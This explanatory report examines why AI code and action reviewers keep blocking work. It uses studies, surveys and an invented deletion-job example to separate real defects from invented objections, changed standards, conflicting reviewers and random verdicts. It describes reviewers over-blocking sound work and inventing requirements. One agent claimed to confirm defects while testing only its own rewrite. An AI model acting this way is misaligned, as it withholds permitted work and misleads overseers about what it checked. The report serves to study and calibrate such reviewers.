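# When an AI Safety Reviewer Keeps Blocking: Telling Real Defects from Changed Standards and Rewarded Fault-Finding

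## What automated reviewers do, and why a block can persist

An automated reviewer is an AI system, usually a large language model with access to some tools, that examines work before it takes effect. The work may be a change to a program, a command that an AI agent is about to run, a plan, or a written argument that a system is safe. The reviewer can raise objections, each about one fault, and in many setups it can also issue a block, a verdict that stops the work. The author is the agent or person who produced the work. Author and reviewer both work for a principal, the person or organisation with the final say.

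Normally, after a block, the author repairs the fault and resubmits, and the reviewer approves. Sometimes, though, the cycle of review, repair and resubmission (a round) repeats five or six times, and every round ends in another block. The principal then has to work out whether the work is still defective or something is wrong with the review, and cannot do so from the verdicts alone.

### Where reviewers sit

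Most of what researchers know about AI reviewers comes from code review. *The End of Code Review* (Monperrus, 2026) traces the formal practice to 1976, when Fagan described a multi-stage inspection process at IBM. The usual process today is lighter. An author submits a pull request, which is a proposed set of changes to shared code, and reviewers comment on particular lines. The author then revises, and the reviewers accept the change, reject it or wait for another version (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026, *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*). An AI system can take over part or all of the reviewer's role. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, runs its AI reviewer on nearly every pull request but leaves approval to a person, according to its *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code*. Monperrus argues for a stronger arrangement, in which an agent's review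 runs automatically, like a compiler, and either passes the change or blocks it. Unlike a comment, which the author can ignore, a block stands until the reviewer withdraws it or somebody overrules it.

AI code review is now common inside software companies. Newman and colleagues surveyed 2,590 developers at one large company in July and August 2026, and 93% had seen an AI review bot comment on changes they were reviewing. The publication LeadDev ran a smaller survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe, sponsored by CodeRabbit, which sells an AI reviewer. In it, 47% said their organisations rely on AI coding agents to review the code those agents wrote (Kerner, 2026, *Nearly half of surveyed engineers and leaders say the AI agents that...*). AI review is much less common on public code. *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (Selvanayagam and Ghaleb,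 2026) found an AI review on 8.8% of 2.83 million agent-written pull requests, though its method misses reviewers that leave no recognisable signature. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 agent-written pull requests in more popular projects. Most had no review on record, and 59% of those that did had reviews only from AI systems, with no human review to compare them with.

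Other reviewers judge actions instead of code, and they have less time to decide. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, runs inside a sandbox that limits its access to files and the network. When it needs to act outside the sandbox, it asks a separate reviewing agent, which either approves the action or denies it with a reason. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation, Codex must respond to a denial by finding a materially safer path or by stopping to ask the user. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative count of 10,000 actions. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox, and the reviewer examined the other 720 and denied 7. Codex found a safer route in four of the denied cases and stopped to ask the user in three.

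Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has a comparable check, and both products also count denials. Codex halts the agent's turn after three denials in a row, or ten among the last fifty reviews. Claude Code returns to manual approval after three in a row or twenty in a session, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). These counters detect a standoff but don't show whether the denials were correct. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the Claude Code counter as a backstop against a compromised or overeager agent, but three mistaken denials in a row would also trigger it.

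Plans and safety arguments are the hardest material to review. An assurance case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system meets a requirement such as safety or security. The one for an air traffic control system can exceed 500 pages. Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs as Judges*, had four language models review such cases and found them useful assistants that sometimes invented problems or wrote comments too generic to act on. The models were of an older generation, and newer ones may well do better. But no model, however good, can test the claim that a design team has considered every serious hazard the way an engineer can test a program by running it. Findings from code review therefore apply only partly to safety arguments, and least where they depend on a test.

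### A change that the reviewer blocks six times

In an invented example, a company asks a coding agent to write a nightly job that deletes a customer's personal data ninety days after the customer closes an account but keeps the invoices for the tax authorities. An AI reviewer must approve the change before it can go into the shared code.

The reviewer blocks the first version because the job deletes invoices. The agent exempts the invoice table, but the reviewer blocks the job again because it still empties an archive of older invoices. The agent then exempts every table with "invoice" in its name. One of these holds home addresses, which the job should delete, so the reviewer blocks it a third time. After the agent fixes this, the reviewer objects that the job lacks a dry-run mode, which would list what the job would delete without deleting it. No earlier version had one, and the instructions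 didn't require it. The agent adds it. The fifth objection is that the job will crash if a closed account has no closing date, although the database doesn't allow such accounts. By the sixth round, the company has added a second reviewer, for privacy, which blocks any log that contains account numbers, while the first reviewer requires a log of every account deleted. An engineer then submits the sixth version to the first reviewer twice more, unchanged, and gets one approval and one block.

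The case is simplified, but it separates six causes of a repeated block that look the same from outside. A real defect may remain, or each repair may create a new one. The standard may have changed. The reviewer may over-report, meaning it raises objections more readily than the evidence and consequences warrant. Several reviewers may make demands that no single version can satisfy, as with the two logs. The verdict may also be partly random.

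The archived invoices are a real defect that survived a repair, and a principal should consider this possibility first. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) reports that authors at OpenAI changed their code after 52.7% of the automated reviewer's comments, though an author may change code to satisfy a comment that was wrong. A defect can also survive because the reviewer blocks for the wrong reason. *From Verdict to Diagnosis* (2026) describes a test in which a reviewing agent with free access to the whole code base examined three changes, twice each. Every change contained a security flaw that could be found only by comparing it with similar code elsewhere. Four of the six reviews blocked the change, but none identified the flaw. An author who fixes everything listed in such a review will still leave the flaw in place, so the next block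 will also be justified.

A repair that breaks something, like the exemption that spared the home addresses, can start from a mistaken objection. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (Farrag, 2026) cites an experiment by Mao and colleagues in which agents, across six kinds of task, damaged correct work after being told it was faulty. A mistaken objection can thus lead to a needless edit that introduces a real defect, and the reviewer's next objection is then correct.

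The dry-run mode is a changed standard, a requirement that the reviewer applied in a later round but had not applied to the same matter earlier. People call this moving the goalposts. The new requirement can be sensible, as a dry run is for a job that deletes things, and often the only problem is that nobody wrote the standard down. In the LeadDev survey, 14% of respondents said their organisations have clear, consistently applied standards for reviewing AI-generated code. Without a written standard, the reviewer has to choose one in each round, and little ensures that it chooses the same one each time.

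How much reviewers over-report is disputed. Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, gave five models short programs with written requirements and found that the models often rejected correct code, more so when the prompt also asked for an explanation and a fix. Farrag calculated an average rejection rate of 60.7% under that fuller prompt, then repeated the experiment with six current models and got 20.3% under the same scoring. Farrag also found that part of the released checking code had never run its own tests, and new counterexamples exposed defects in 79 programs that had passed a first audit of the labels. With corrected labels, the rate fell to 5.9%. Newer models account for some of the drop, but some of the apparent over-reporting consisted of correct objections to programs wrongly labeled correct. A principal who is certain that the work is sound could be making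 the same mistake.

*VeeReview* (2026) reports an experiment in which one model scored 19 pull requests three times each under identical conditions. Its complete verdict was the same all three times for only a third of them. This random variation can easily explain a single surprising block, but it is a poor explanation of a long run. If a reviewer wrongly blocked sound work 5.9% of the time, and each round were independent, six wrong blocks in a row would occur about once in 24 million cases. Even if it wrongly blocked sound work half the time, six in a row would occur only once in 64. When a long run of blocks is mistaken, the more likely cause is an error that repeats, such as misreading the same requirement in the same way every time.

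Several of these causes can affect one dispute, or even one review, which may contain both a correct objection and an invented one. All of them can arise without bad intent by the reviewer, for example from a vague requirement, a cautious instruction or a missing file.

### False blocks and false approvals

A reviewer can stop work that meets its requirements (a false block) or let through work with a defect that the review should have caught (a false approval). Suppose a reviewer examines 100 changes, of which 10 are defective.

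| | Reviewer blocks | Reviewer approves | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defective changes | 9 | 1 (false approval) | 10 |
| Sound changes | 6 (false blocks) | 84 | 90 |
| Total | 15 | 85 | 100 |

The false-block rate is 6 out of 90, or about 7%, and the false-approval rate is 1 out of 10. Precision and recall measure objections and defects instead of whole changes. Precision is the share of the reviewer's objections that are correct, and recall is the share of the real defects that the reviewer finds. If every defective change has exactly one defect, and every block rests on one objection that names the defect where there is one, then precision is 9 out of 15, or 60%, and recall is 9 out of 10. Real reviews don't always fit these assumptions. For example, the blocks that missed the security flaw count as correct verdicts but add nothing to precision or recall.

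Precision can be poor even when errors are rare, because sound changes usually outnumber defective ones. At the rates Farrag measured for the fuller prompt, a reviewer given 100 changes, 10 of them defective, would block about ten correctly and five wrongly. About a third of its blocks would be mistaken, even though it would misjudge only about 6% of the sound changes.

A reviewer that blocks fewer harmless actions also tends to miss more dangerous ones. The check in Claude Code begins with a fast filter, which Anthropic instructs to "err on the side of blocking". On 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's employees, the filter alone blocked 8.5% of the harmless ones. A slower second pass over the flagged actions reduced this to 0.4%, but the share of overeager, dangerous actions that got through rose from 6.6% to 17%, on a small set of 52. Anthropic designed the fast filter to over-report, with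 a second pass to recheck what it flags, and without that pass the filter would look like an obstinate reviewer.

The principal can also respond to a block wrongly in two ways. They might overrule a correct reviewer, and the nightly job would then go live and destroy the invoices. Or they might obey a mistaken reviewer, and the agent would keep writing checks for missing closing dates, which can't occur, and risk breaking something with each edit. Which mistake does more harm depends on the work.

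Simply handing the decision to a person doesn't help much either. Anthropic paid 1,053 testers to work through a coding session in which a plainly dangerous command took the place of one routine permission request. The testers refused the command 13.6% of the time, while the automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic was studying its own product, however, and the testers were not working on their own projects. People do look harder at some things than at others. Claude Code users reject 3% of permission requests but 39% of the plans Claude submits for approval. Still, a principal who overrules a block after a quick reading may well be less reliable than the automated reviewer.

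The principal should check the objections first, because a defect that somebody can reproduce must be dealt with whatever the reviewer's habits are. The next steps are to measure the reviewer's error rate on work of known quality, and then to compare the rounds to see whether the standard has changed. The principal should consider whether the reviewer's training or instructions reward fault-finding only after these checks, since starting there would provide a reason to dismiss correct objections too. The principal can then weigh the harm of blocking sound work against the harm of approving defective work, decide whether another round would help, correct the reviewer's rewards and instructions, and settle any remaining block.

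## Check whether each objection describes a real defect

A single review can mix correct and invented objections, so the principal should check them one at a time. For each objection, the reviewer should state where the fault is, which written requirement it violates, and an input or scenario that shows the failure. Someone then tests the work on that input or scenario and compares the result with the requirement.

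Jin and Chen recommend much the same rule. They want the reviewer to cite the exact clause, trace a concrete input to the wrong output, and separate possible risks from confirmed violations. Farrag gives an example of an objection that meets this standard. Claude Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models, rejected a short program meant to compute the greatest common divisor of two numbers. Haiku traced the program on 35 and 21. The first step produced 14 and 21, and the second produced 14 and 21 again, so the program would never finish. Haiku proposed moving one term, and the repaired program returned 7, the right answer. A developer can check this in a few minutes without trusting the model.

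In the invented case of the nightly deletion job, the objection about archived invoices also passes. It cites the line that empties the archive, the requirement to keep invoices, and the scenario of a customer with an old invoice who closed their account ninety-one days ago. An engineer can create that customer in a copy of the database, run the job and look for the invoice. The objection about missing closing dates fails because the engineer cannot create a closed account without a date. The demand for a dry-run mode fails at an earlier step because no written requirement mentions one. The principal decides whether to make it a new requirement.

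### Getting the test right

The test has to run the version that the author submitted. Farrag found that one agent almost never did this. OpenAI's Codex agent reviewed 300 short programs with permission to run code, and its logs contain commands for 171 of the reviews. In 168 of those, the agent replaced the submitted program with its own fix and then ran only the fix. It ran the program as submitted once. The agent rejected the program in all 171 reviews. Running only the fix doesn't test whether the original had the alleged fault. When a reviewer reports that it has confirmed a defect by running the code, the principal should ask for the command and its output.

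A test's own output can also look like a defect. *Refute-or-Promote* (Agarwal, 2026) describes a month-long search for security flaws using teams of AI agents. One test appeared to show that wolfSSL, a cryptographic library, was leaking secret data, but the test had picked up a value that it had computed itself.

The expected answer can be wrong as well. One programming task in Farrag's study is to find the smallest number whose factorial is divisible by a given number. The task's example gives 4 as the answer for 5, but the factorial of 4 is 24, which isn't divisible by 5. A program that follows the written requirement would fail that example. When a requirement and its example conflict, testing can't settle the objection, and the principal has to say which one holds.

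If the failure appears, the defect is real, but the reviewer's diagnosis may be wrong. Jin and Chen looked at cases where models had correctly rejected faulty programs. The models described the visible failure correctly at least 91% of the time, but they named the right type of bug in only 38% to 75% of cases, depending on the model and the set of programs. One program, meant to count the digits of a number, stopped when the number reached 12 instead of 0. The model correctly reported that the count would be wrong, but it attributed the error to missing logic when the fault was a single wrong value. Farrag used an easier test, whether the explanation pointed to the faulty part of the program, and AI judges found that 99.5% of reviews by newer models passed. Even so, the author should confirm the cause before repairing anything.

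If the failure doesn't appear in the run, the objection is wrong as the reviewer stated it, but the work may still fail on an untested input.

### Common kinds of unfounded objection

Jin and Chen sorted 4,190 explanations that models gave for rejecting programs labelled correct. The table lists all their categories except the catch-all. The examples are invented and assume a version of the deletion job that meets its requirements.

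| Category | Example | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Logic error | "The date logic is wrong," with no account that the job mishandles | Ask for one such account |
| Added requirement | The job must email customers before it deletes their data | Look for the requirement |
| Boundary error | The job deletes data on day 89 instead of day 90 | Run it on accounts closed 89 and 90 days ago |
| Misread requirement | The ninety days should start at the customer's last purchase | Reread the requirement |
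| Overthought edge case | The job mishandles accounts closed in 1969, long before the company existed | Find out whether such an account can exist |
| Assumed type | The job fails on dates stored as text, although the database stores them as dates | Look at the database |
| Imagined runtime error | The job crashes on a closed account with no closing date | Try to create one |
| Performance complaint | The job reads the customer table twice, although it has all night to run | Look for a time limit in the requirements |
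| Readability complaint | The variable names are too short | Look for a style rule that can block a change |
| Precision error | Rounding could move the deadline, although the job counts whole days | Run it on the day of the deadline |
| Vague description | "The job may not be robust" | Ask for a scenario in which it fails |

Claims of a logic error made up 48.2% of the explanations, and Jin and Chen note that these often came without a counterexample. Added requirements accounted for 14.1%, boundary errors for 13.2% and misread requirements for 11.7%. Complaints about speed, style and precision were rare. The most common unfounded objection in this study was therefore a confident claim that the program gives wrong results. The quickest way to test such a claim is to ask for an input that produces a wrong result.

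It also helps to check whether the reviewer's explanation supports its verdict. Jin and Chen found 61 reviews in which the verdict from GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, contradicted the explanation. In 93% of them, GPT-4o rejected a program that its explanation described as fine.

But an objection in any of these categories can be true, because the categories describe only what the reviewer claims. A program may really fail on an extreme input, even when the objection looks like an overthought edge case, and running the program on that input can show whether it does. Jin and Chen could call the objections unfounded only because their benchmarks (published sets of test problems) had labelled the programs correct. Farrag later showed that many of those labels were wrong.

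### Using the reviewer's fix as a test

Reviewers often propose a fix along with an objection, and Jin and Chen use it to test the objection automatically. Their filter starts when a model has rejected a program and supplied a corrected version. It runs both versions on the benchmark's own tests and on extra tests, which GPT-4o writes from the requirement. What happens next depends on the results:

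- If both versions pass and give the same outputs, the fix changed nothing that matters, and the filter turns the rejection into an approval.
- If the submitted version passes and the fix fails, the fix would have broken working code, and the filter again approves.
- If the submitted version fails and the fix passes, the rejection stands.
- If both fail, the extra tests may be demanding too much. The filter goes back to the benchmark's tests alone and asks the model to judge again, up to twice, with the failed tests in view. If that settles nothing, the rejection stands.

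On three benchmarks of short programs, the filter cut false blocks, averaged over five models, from 54.8% to 16.3% on HumanEval, from 69.0% to 28.9% on MBPP and from 51.0% to 24.0% on QuixBugs. False approvals rose in most cases, by at most 2.5 percentage points.

The rule for a failed fix seems the weakest part of the filter. A reviewer can find a real defect and then repair it badly. If the tests are thin, the defective original will pass them while the bad repair fails, so the filter approves the original. Even when Farrag reran the filter with better tests, it turned 11 correct rejections of faulty programs into approvals. A team using such a filter should treat a failed fix as a reason to reject the fix, and test the objection separately.

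Both rules also depend on tests that cover the disputed behaviour. Farrag got almost the same results when the filter used only the examples printed in the requirements, which any team would have. But the tasks were small, self-contained functions with clear instructions, and a change to a large system may come with no example of the behaviour it adds.

### Many of the "false" objections were correct

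Jin and Chen compared three prompts. The first asked only whether the program met the requirement, the second also asked for an explanation, and the third asked for an explanation and a fix. The rate of false blocks rose most for GPT-4o on MBPP, from 35.9% with the first prompt to 87.9% with the third.

For the replication in November 2026, Farrag used the same programs and prompts but tested six newer models from six companies, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5. The table shows the average share of supposedly correct programs that the models rejected.

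| Models and labels | Verdict only | Verdict, explanation and fix |
|---|---|---|
| Five older models, original labels | 41.9% | 60.7% |
| Six newer models, original labels | 14.9% | 20.3% |
| Six newer models, after an audit with stronger tests | 10.6% | 16.0% |
| Six newer models, after checks against the written requirements | 3.7% | 5.9% |

The top two rows use the same scoring, so the drop between them comes from the newer models and from changes in how Farrag ran them, which the study can't separate. From the second row down, the models stay the same and the labels change. The bottom two rows also include Java translations of some programs and average the results differently, so the corrected labels explain most but perhaps not all of the later drop.

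The checking code for MBPP never ran its own tests. Each test defined a function containing three assertions, which are statements of what the program should return, but nothing called that function. Any program that loaded without crashing therefore passed, including all 533 of the "correct" entries and 252 of the faulty ones. When Farrag ran the assertions, 507 of the "correct" entries passed and none of the faulty ones did. The 533 entries also contained only 91 different programs, so one bad label could count against a reviewer several times. Eight defective programs were counted 46 times in total.

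Farrag removed the programs that failed stronger public tests, then examined the 135 that still counted as "correct" but that at least one model had rejected under the fullest prompt. Of these, 77 were defective. Earlier counterexamples had already exposed 38 of them, and the new search found the other 39. The requirement was ambiguous for another 29 programs, Farrag found no defect in 23, and the remaining six kept their earlier classification. For 29 of the 39 newly found defects, a model that rejected the program had correctly identified the fault.

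So more than half of the programs that the reviewer seemed to have rejected unfairly were broken, and in many cases the reviewer had said how. A principal facing a stubborn reviewer does better to run the reviewer's input than to reply that all the tests pass, because the tests may not cover that input and, as with MBPP, may not even run.

Farrag's rerun of the filter supports the same conclusion. In 82 cases, the submitted program and the model's fix gave different outputs on some generated input. The requirement allowed the input in 64 of those cases, and it supported the fix's output in 57 and the submitted program's in only 2. The filter was meant to catch needless objections, but it also produced counterexamples to the labels. A principal can use it for this purpose by finding an input on which the two versions differ and checking the requirement to see which output is right.

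The lowest rates depend on what counts as a defect. Of the 39 new defects, 22 appeared only at a numeric limit, for instance when a number grew too large for the program to store. If Farrag counts programs with only this kind of fault as correct, the false-block rates rise from 3.7% to 5.0% and from 5.9% to 8.7%. Such a fault matters only if someone will use numbers that large, which the requirement may not specify. Farrag also looked for defects mainly in programs that a model had rejected, so the corrected rates may be slightly too low. All of the programs were short. Reviews of large changes have more room for invented faults and wrong labels, and nobody has done a comparable audit of them.

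Farrag showed the models in advance what each program returned on the requirement's own examples, but this made little difference. It lowered false blocks by 1.5 percentage points after the audit and had no clear effect after the checks against the written requirements. One likely reason is that the examples seldom tested the behaviour in dispute, which requires a test written for the particular objection.

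### Why a second model is a poor substitute for a test

Asking another model whether an objection is right is easier than building a test, but Agarwal shows that it can go badly wrong. More than 80 agents worked on OpenSSL, a library that encrypts a large share of internet traffic, and endorsed a claim that it had a flaw called a padding oracle. A padding oracle lets an attacker send altered encrypted messages and learn from differences in the replies whether each one decrypted to properly formatted data. With enough replies, the attacker can recover the original message. Ten agents assigned to check the finding, including a more capable model acting as arbiter, unanimously confirmed it.

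Then a fresh agent compiled OpenSSL and ran three test cases. The two that used wrong keys returned identical values, so an attacker could not have told them apart, and the flaw didn't exist. Every agent had assumed that properly formatted data meant OpenSSL had recovered the real key, so eighty more agents making the same assumption would not have exposed the mistake. When an attacker alters the message, OpenSSL recovers a wrong key, and a later check fails in the same way as it does for badly formatted data.

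Agreement can be just as misleading when the models reject an objection. In Little CMS, a colour-management library, Agarwal's agents unanimously dismissed a possible overflow, an error in which a number grows too large for its storage. Their grounds were that triggering it would take a file of at least 174 megabytes, which an attacker could not plausibly deliver. Agarwal overrode them, and an agent told to look for other triggers found a 4.8-kilobyte file that worked. The flaw now has an entry in the public register of security vulnerabilities. When a search finds no failing input, the objection may be wrong, or the search may have been too narrow.

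Models from different companies may make somewhat better second reviewers. In one of Agarwal's projects, a model from another family found errors in 3 of 19 repairs that models from the first family had approved. These case histories come from one person's work and include no controlled comparison, so they can't establish how often reviewers agree on a wrong answer. They do show that dozens of agents can agree unanimously and still be wrong, and that a test that takes little effort can reveal whether they are.

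Qiu and Gill (2026), in *Adversarial Review*, tested a smaller arrangement in which one AI agent reviews a change, a second criticises the review, and the two exchange messages until they agree. They ran it on 100 real pull requests and had another model compare the final comments with those of the human reviewers. They scored each method with F1, which combines precision and recall into a number between 0 and 1. The pair scored 0.457, lower than the 0.495 scored by a single AI reviewer.

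Two cases suggest why. In one, the reviewer reported a real bug along with two or three hedged concerns. The critic, a second agent, agreed with all of them and added a speculative bug of its own, and the judging model marked three of the five resulting comments as fabricated. In the other, the reviewer approved the change and the critic raised a real bug. The reviewer replied confidently without citing any code, the critic gave in, and the bug was dropped from the review.

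Qiu and Gill then changed the instructions to require evidence, without adding another agent. A critic that disagreed had to cite code contradicting the reviewer's objection or say that it had only a concern. If the critic had only a concern, the reviewer had to cite code confirming the bug or drop the objection. The score rose to 0.533, the best of the methods they compared. The improvement is modest, and they wrote the new instructions after studying failures on the same benchmark. The scoring is also imperfect, since a correct comment that no human made can count as an error.

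The pair did better at helping an agent write code than at judging code. On a set of programming problems, solutions passed 87% of the time with the pair and 77% without review. In a repair to Matplotlib, a plotting library, the critic led the coding agent from the visible symptom to its cause. A second model can therefore help by suggesting where to look and what to run, even if its agreement is weak evidence.

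### Objections that nobody can run

Suppose a reviewer blocks a plan for a safety evaluation because "a model could recognise the test and behave well only while it lasts." No one can settle this by running the plan. The three demands still apply, but the place is now a step in the argument, the requirement is the claim that step is meant to support, and the scenario is a case in which all the evidence is as described and the conclusion is still false. The reviewer might describe a model that notices the artificial file names in the test environment. That is specific enough to investigate, for instance by changing the file names and seeing whether the model's behaviour changes.

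Agarwal met a similar problem when looking for defects in the written C++ standard, which can't be run like a program. One substitute was to give the same test program to several compilers and consult the standard wherever they disagreed. A text's history can also help. Several agents had confirmed one defect that turned out to be a deliberate design decision, recorded only in a proposal's revision notes. It is worth checking whether an odd-looking step in a safety argument was deliberate before repairing it.

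Some objections still come down to judgement after all this, and the evidence on AI judgement there is discouraging. In *TASTE* (August 2026), Baig, Joren and Benton tested whether models can tell which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers would prefer. Ten researchers scored 135 proposals written by an AI model, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues then kept 92 pairs of proposals in which one researcher was highly confident and had scored the two at least two points apart on a five-point scale. They estimate that other researchers agree with these choices 77% of the time, while guessing would match them 50% of the time. The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, and the weakest about 41%. Baig and colleagues place Fable 5 narrowly above chance and every other model within the range that guessing could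 produce.

Some of the models' errors had little to do with research quality. Reversing the order of two proposals changed a model's stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that prompted it, despite instructions not to.

TASTE measures preferences between whole proposals, not whether a particular objection is true. A model could rank proposals poorly and still notice that an experiment lacks a control group. The benchmark is also small, and some proposals appear in as many as ten pairs. A commenter on the forum post about *TASTE* estimated that the researchers had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal and that Fable 5 had used little computation, and considered both too little for a considered opinion. Fable 5 did improve with more effort, from 48% at its lowest setting to 60% at its highest,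 but that is still well below the 77% estimated for researchers.

A reviewer's verdict on a research design can also depend heavily on its instructions. *SoundnessBench* (2026) tests whether models can separate sound machine-learning proposals from weak ones. With a standard prompt, Llama 3.3 70B, an older open model, recognised 5.4% of the weak proposals and all of the sound ones. With an aggressive prompt and the same proposals, it recognised 55.6% of the weak ones but rejected about a quarter of the sound ones. When no test is available to check the reviewer's verdict, a block may reflect the wording of the prompt as much as the quality of the work.

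Human judgement is also an unreliable standard here. Before discussion and filtering, the researchers in TASTE agreed with one another on only 53% of comparisons, barely better than chance. Baig and colleagues used a model to sort the reasons for disagreement that came up in the discussions. In 17% of cases one researcher had misread the proposal, in 9% one didn't know about relevant earlier work, in 6% both found the text confusing, and in 5% it was unclear how far the proposal had to answer its prompt. Rereading, rewriting or searching the literature can resolve such disagreements. Another 23% came from different expectations about the facts, such as how well a technique would carry over to new cases, and 21% from different views of what makes research valuable.

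A principal can sort an untestable objection in the same way, by finding out why the reviewer and the author disagree. If the reviewer has misread the argument or missed a source, someone can show it the passage. If the reviewer expects a technique to fail and the author expects it to work, a small experiment may narrow the disagreement. Any remaining disagreement is about how much risk or uncertainty to accept. On that question, a model's claim that "this design is unsound" deserves little weight without specific reasons. The principal should ask people who know the field, preferably several, and have them give their views separately before they discuss it.

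## Measure how often the reviewer is wrong

When a reviewer raises more objections than anyone has time to test, or some that nobody can test, the principal needs to know how often the reviewer is wrong. The principal can measure this by giving the reviewer known items, which are pieces of work already shown to be sound or defective, and counting the false blocks and false approvals.

*RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) ran such a test on twelve language models. It used 114 pairs of short hardware modules in Verilog, a language for describing digital circuits. Each pair had one sound module and one defective module for the same specification, and each model judged one module at a time without running anything. Together the models blocked sound modules 325 times and approved defective ones 59 times. Eleven of the twelve missed at most 3.5% of the defective modules, but the share of sound modules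 they blocked ranged from 2% to 59%. The usual mistakes were misapplied Verilog rules, invented requirements and objections to legal but newer syntax.

A published rate is a poor guide to a reviewer's performance on other work. Claude Haiku 5.5 blocked 1.8% of Mahmud's sound modules. In Farrag's replication, the same model, when prompted for an explanation and a fix, blocked 18.6% of the short programs that had passed the first label audit. Remaining label errors inflate the second figure, but the language, tasks and prompt also differed. A principal has to measure the reviewer on the kind of work it reviews.

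### Collecting known items

A company's own history is the best source of test items. Changes that have run for a long time without repair can serve as sound items, and versions that engineers later had to fix can serve as defective ones. In the invented deletion-job example, the version that emptied the invoice archive would make a good defective item.

If the history is too short, one option is to plant defects, but these are easier to find than real ones. On 42 designs, Mahmud compared real bugs with bugs made by changing a single operator or value. The twelve models approved the code in 28 of 504 cases with real bugs and 9 of 504 with planted ones. Mahmud suggests that real bugs are harder to spot because they sit inside code that a model wrote to look right, whereas a swapped operator stands out. A test that uses only planted defects will therefore make false approvals look rarer than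 they are.

*Fixed or Deleted?* (2026) shows how to plant defects carefully. The experimenter put defects in 25 of 30 realistic pull requests. Before opening each one, the experimenter wrote a check for every defect and confirmed that the check found the defect in the changed code and not in the original. Only five pull requests were clean, too few to measure false blocks. *A semi-autonomous multi-agent pipeline for high-energy astrophysics research with enforced provenance* (2026) used 65 planted defects and 69 sound controls, and tried several models as the reviewer. The pipeline's checks stopped 64 of the 65 defects, but the test also recorded 113 false rejections. In every false rejection, a GPT model had judged the change's tests inadequate.

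Edits that don't change meaning can also expose false blocks, without anyone having to establish that each new item is sound. *Where the Verifier Fails* (Xin, 2026) tested four programs that mark answers to mathematics problems. Xin altered the reference answers in ways that could not change their meaning, such as adding a full stop, so every rejection was a mistake. The programs accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the altered answers. The equivalent for code is to rename a variable or reorder two independent functions. If the reviewer approves one version and blocks the other, one of the verdicts is wrong, whatever the quality of the code.

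Xin also counted missing verdicts separately. One program returned a verdict on only 87.3% of the altered answers, but every verdict it returned was correct. A reviewer that times out and blocks by default needs a different fix from one that misjudges the work.

The reviewer should not be able to tell known items from ordinary submissions. Mahmud removed file names and comments that hinted at the answer. An old change also needs a copy of the code base from before the fix, or a reviewer with access to the history may read about the bug. A model may also have seen public benchmarks in training.

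The reviewer should also judge the known items with its usual tools and instructions. When Mahmud asked models to trace the logic and give their reasons before the verdict instead of after it, GPT-4.1's false blocks fell from 58.8% to 19.3%, but its false approvals rose from 1.8% to 8.8%. Error rates measured before a prompt change of that size no longer apply.

### Auditing the labels

Mahmud began with 120 pairs. In six of them, the "defective" module did the same thing as the sound one and had failed its test only because of how the simulator handles timing or start-up. Mahmud removed those six pairs, which accounted for 59 of the 118 apparent false approvals. One module labelled sound was also mislabelled. All twelve models rejected it, and it turned out to conflict with its specification. In *More Effort or a Different Model?* (2026), a study of AI reviewers judging plausible but wrong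 patches, nine of the apparent false alarms were for patches that shared a defect with the official fix.

Whoever audits the labels should recheck the items on which the reviewer and the label disagree, and also a random sample of those on which they agree. Rechecking only the disagreements can raise the reviewer's score but never lower it, because it misses defective items that were labeled "sound" and that the reviewer approved.

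Defective items can also show how often a reviewer is right to block but gives the wrong reason. Llama 3.3 70B blocked 74% of the defective modules in Mahmud's test but identified the real defect in only 41% of them.

### How many items are enough

If the reviewer blocks none of 20 sound items, its true false-block rate could still be as high as 14% at 95% confidence, because a reviewer with that rate would pass all 20 about 5% of the time ((1 − 0.14)^20 ≈ 0.05). When there are no false blocks, this upper limit is roughly three divided by the number of sound items. Lowering it to 5% takes 59 sound items with no false blocks, and lowering it to 1% takes 299. A single false block among 20 sound items raises the limit to about 22%.

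A small test can still identify a very bad reviewer. If a reviewer wrongly blocked 12 of 20 sound items, the 95% interval for its true false-block rate would be 36% to 81%, which is enough to act on. Distinguishing a 2% rate from a 6% rate takes hundreds of items. In one of Mahmud's runs, Claude Haiku 5.5 wrongly blocked 4 of the 114 sound modules, giving a 95% interval of 1.0% to 8.7%. The same calculations apply to false approvals, using only the defective items.

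These limits assume that the items are unrelated. Ten variants of one change provide little more evidence than one item if the reviewer misreads the same requirement in all of them. In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (Zhu, 2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 marked short science answers against checklists, and five of the 130 checklist lines produced 25 of the 85 errors. Counting errors by requirement may show that one badly worded sentence causes most of the false blocks.

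Zhu also shows why a measure of consistency can't replace known items. One standard reliability statistic was 0.52 both for the model's verdicts and for verdicts with no errors, so it mostly reflected the set of answers and showed very little about the model.

### From error rates to the share of blocks that are wrong

The earlier example, in which about a third of the blocks were mistaken, follows from a general formula. Let *d* be the defect rate, *f* the false-block rate and *a* the false-approval rate. Sound work makes up 1 − *d* of submissions, so the reviewer wrongly blocks *f*(1 − *d*) of everything it sees. It correctly blocks (1 − *a*)*d*. The share of its blocks that are wrong is therefore:

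*f*(1 − *d*) ÷ [*f*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *a*)*d*]

With Farrag's corrected labels, the prompt that asks for an explanation and a fix has a false-block rate of 5.9% and a false-approval rate of 0.8% (1.0% for a verdict alone). At those rates, about 35% of blocks are wrong if 10% of the work is defective, and about 12% are wrong if 30% is. Using the labels as they were before being checked against the written requirements, those shares would be 59% and 27%, so labelling errors can distort the estimate as much as a wrong guess about the defect rate.

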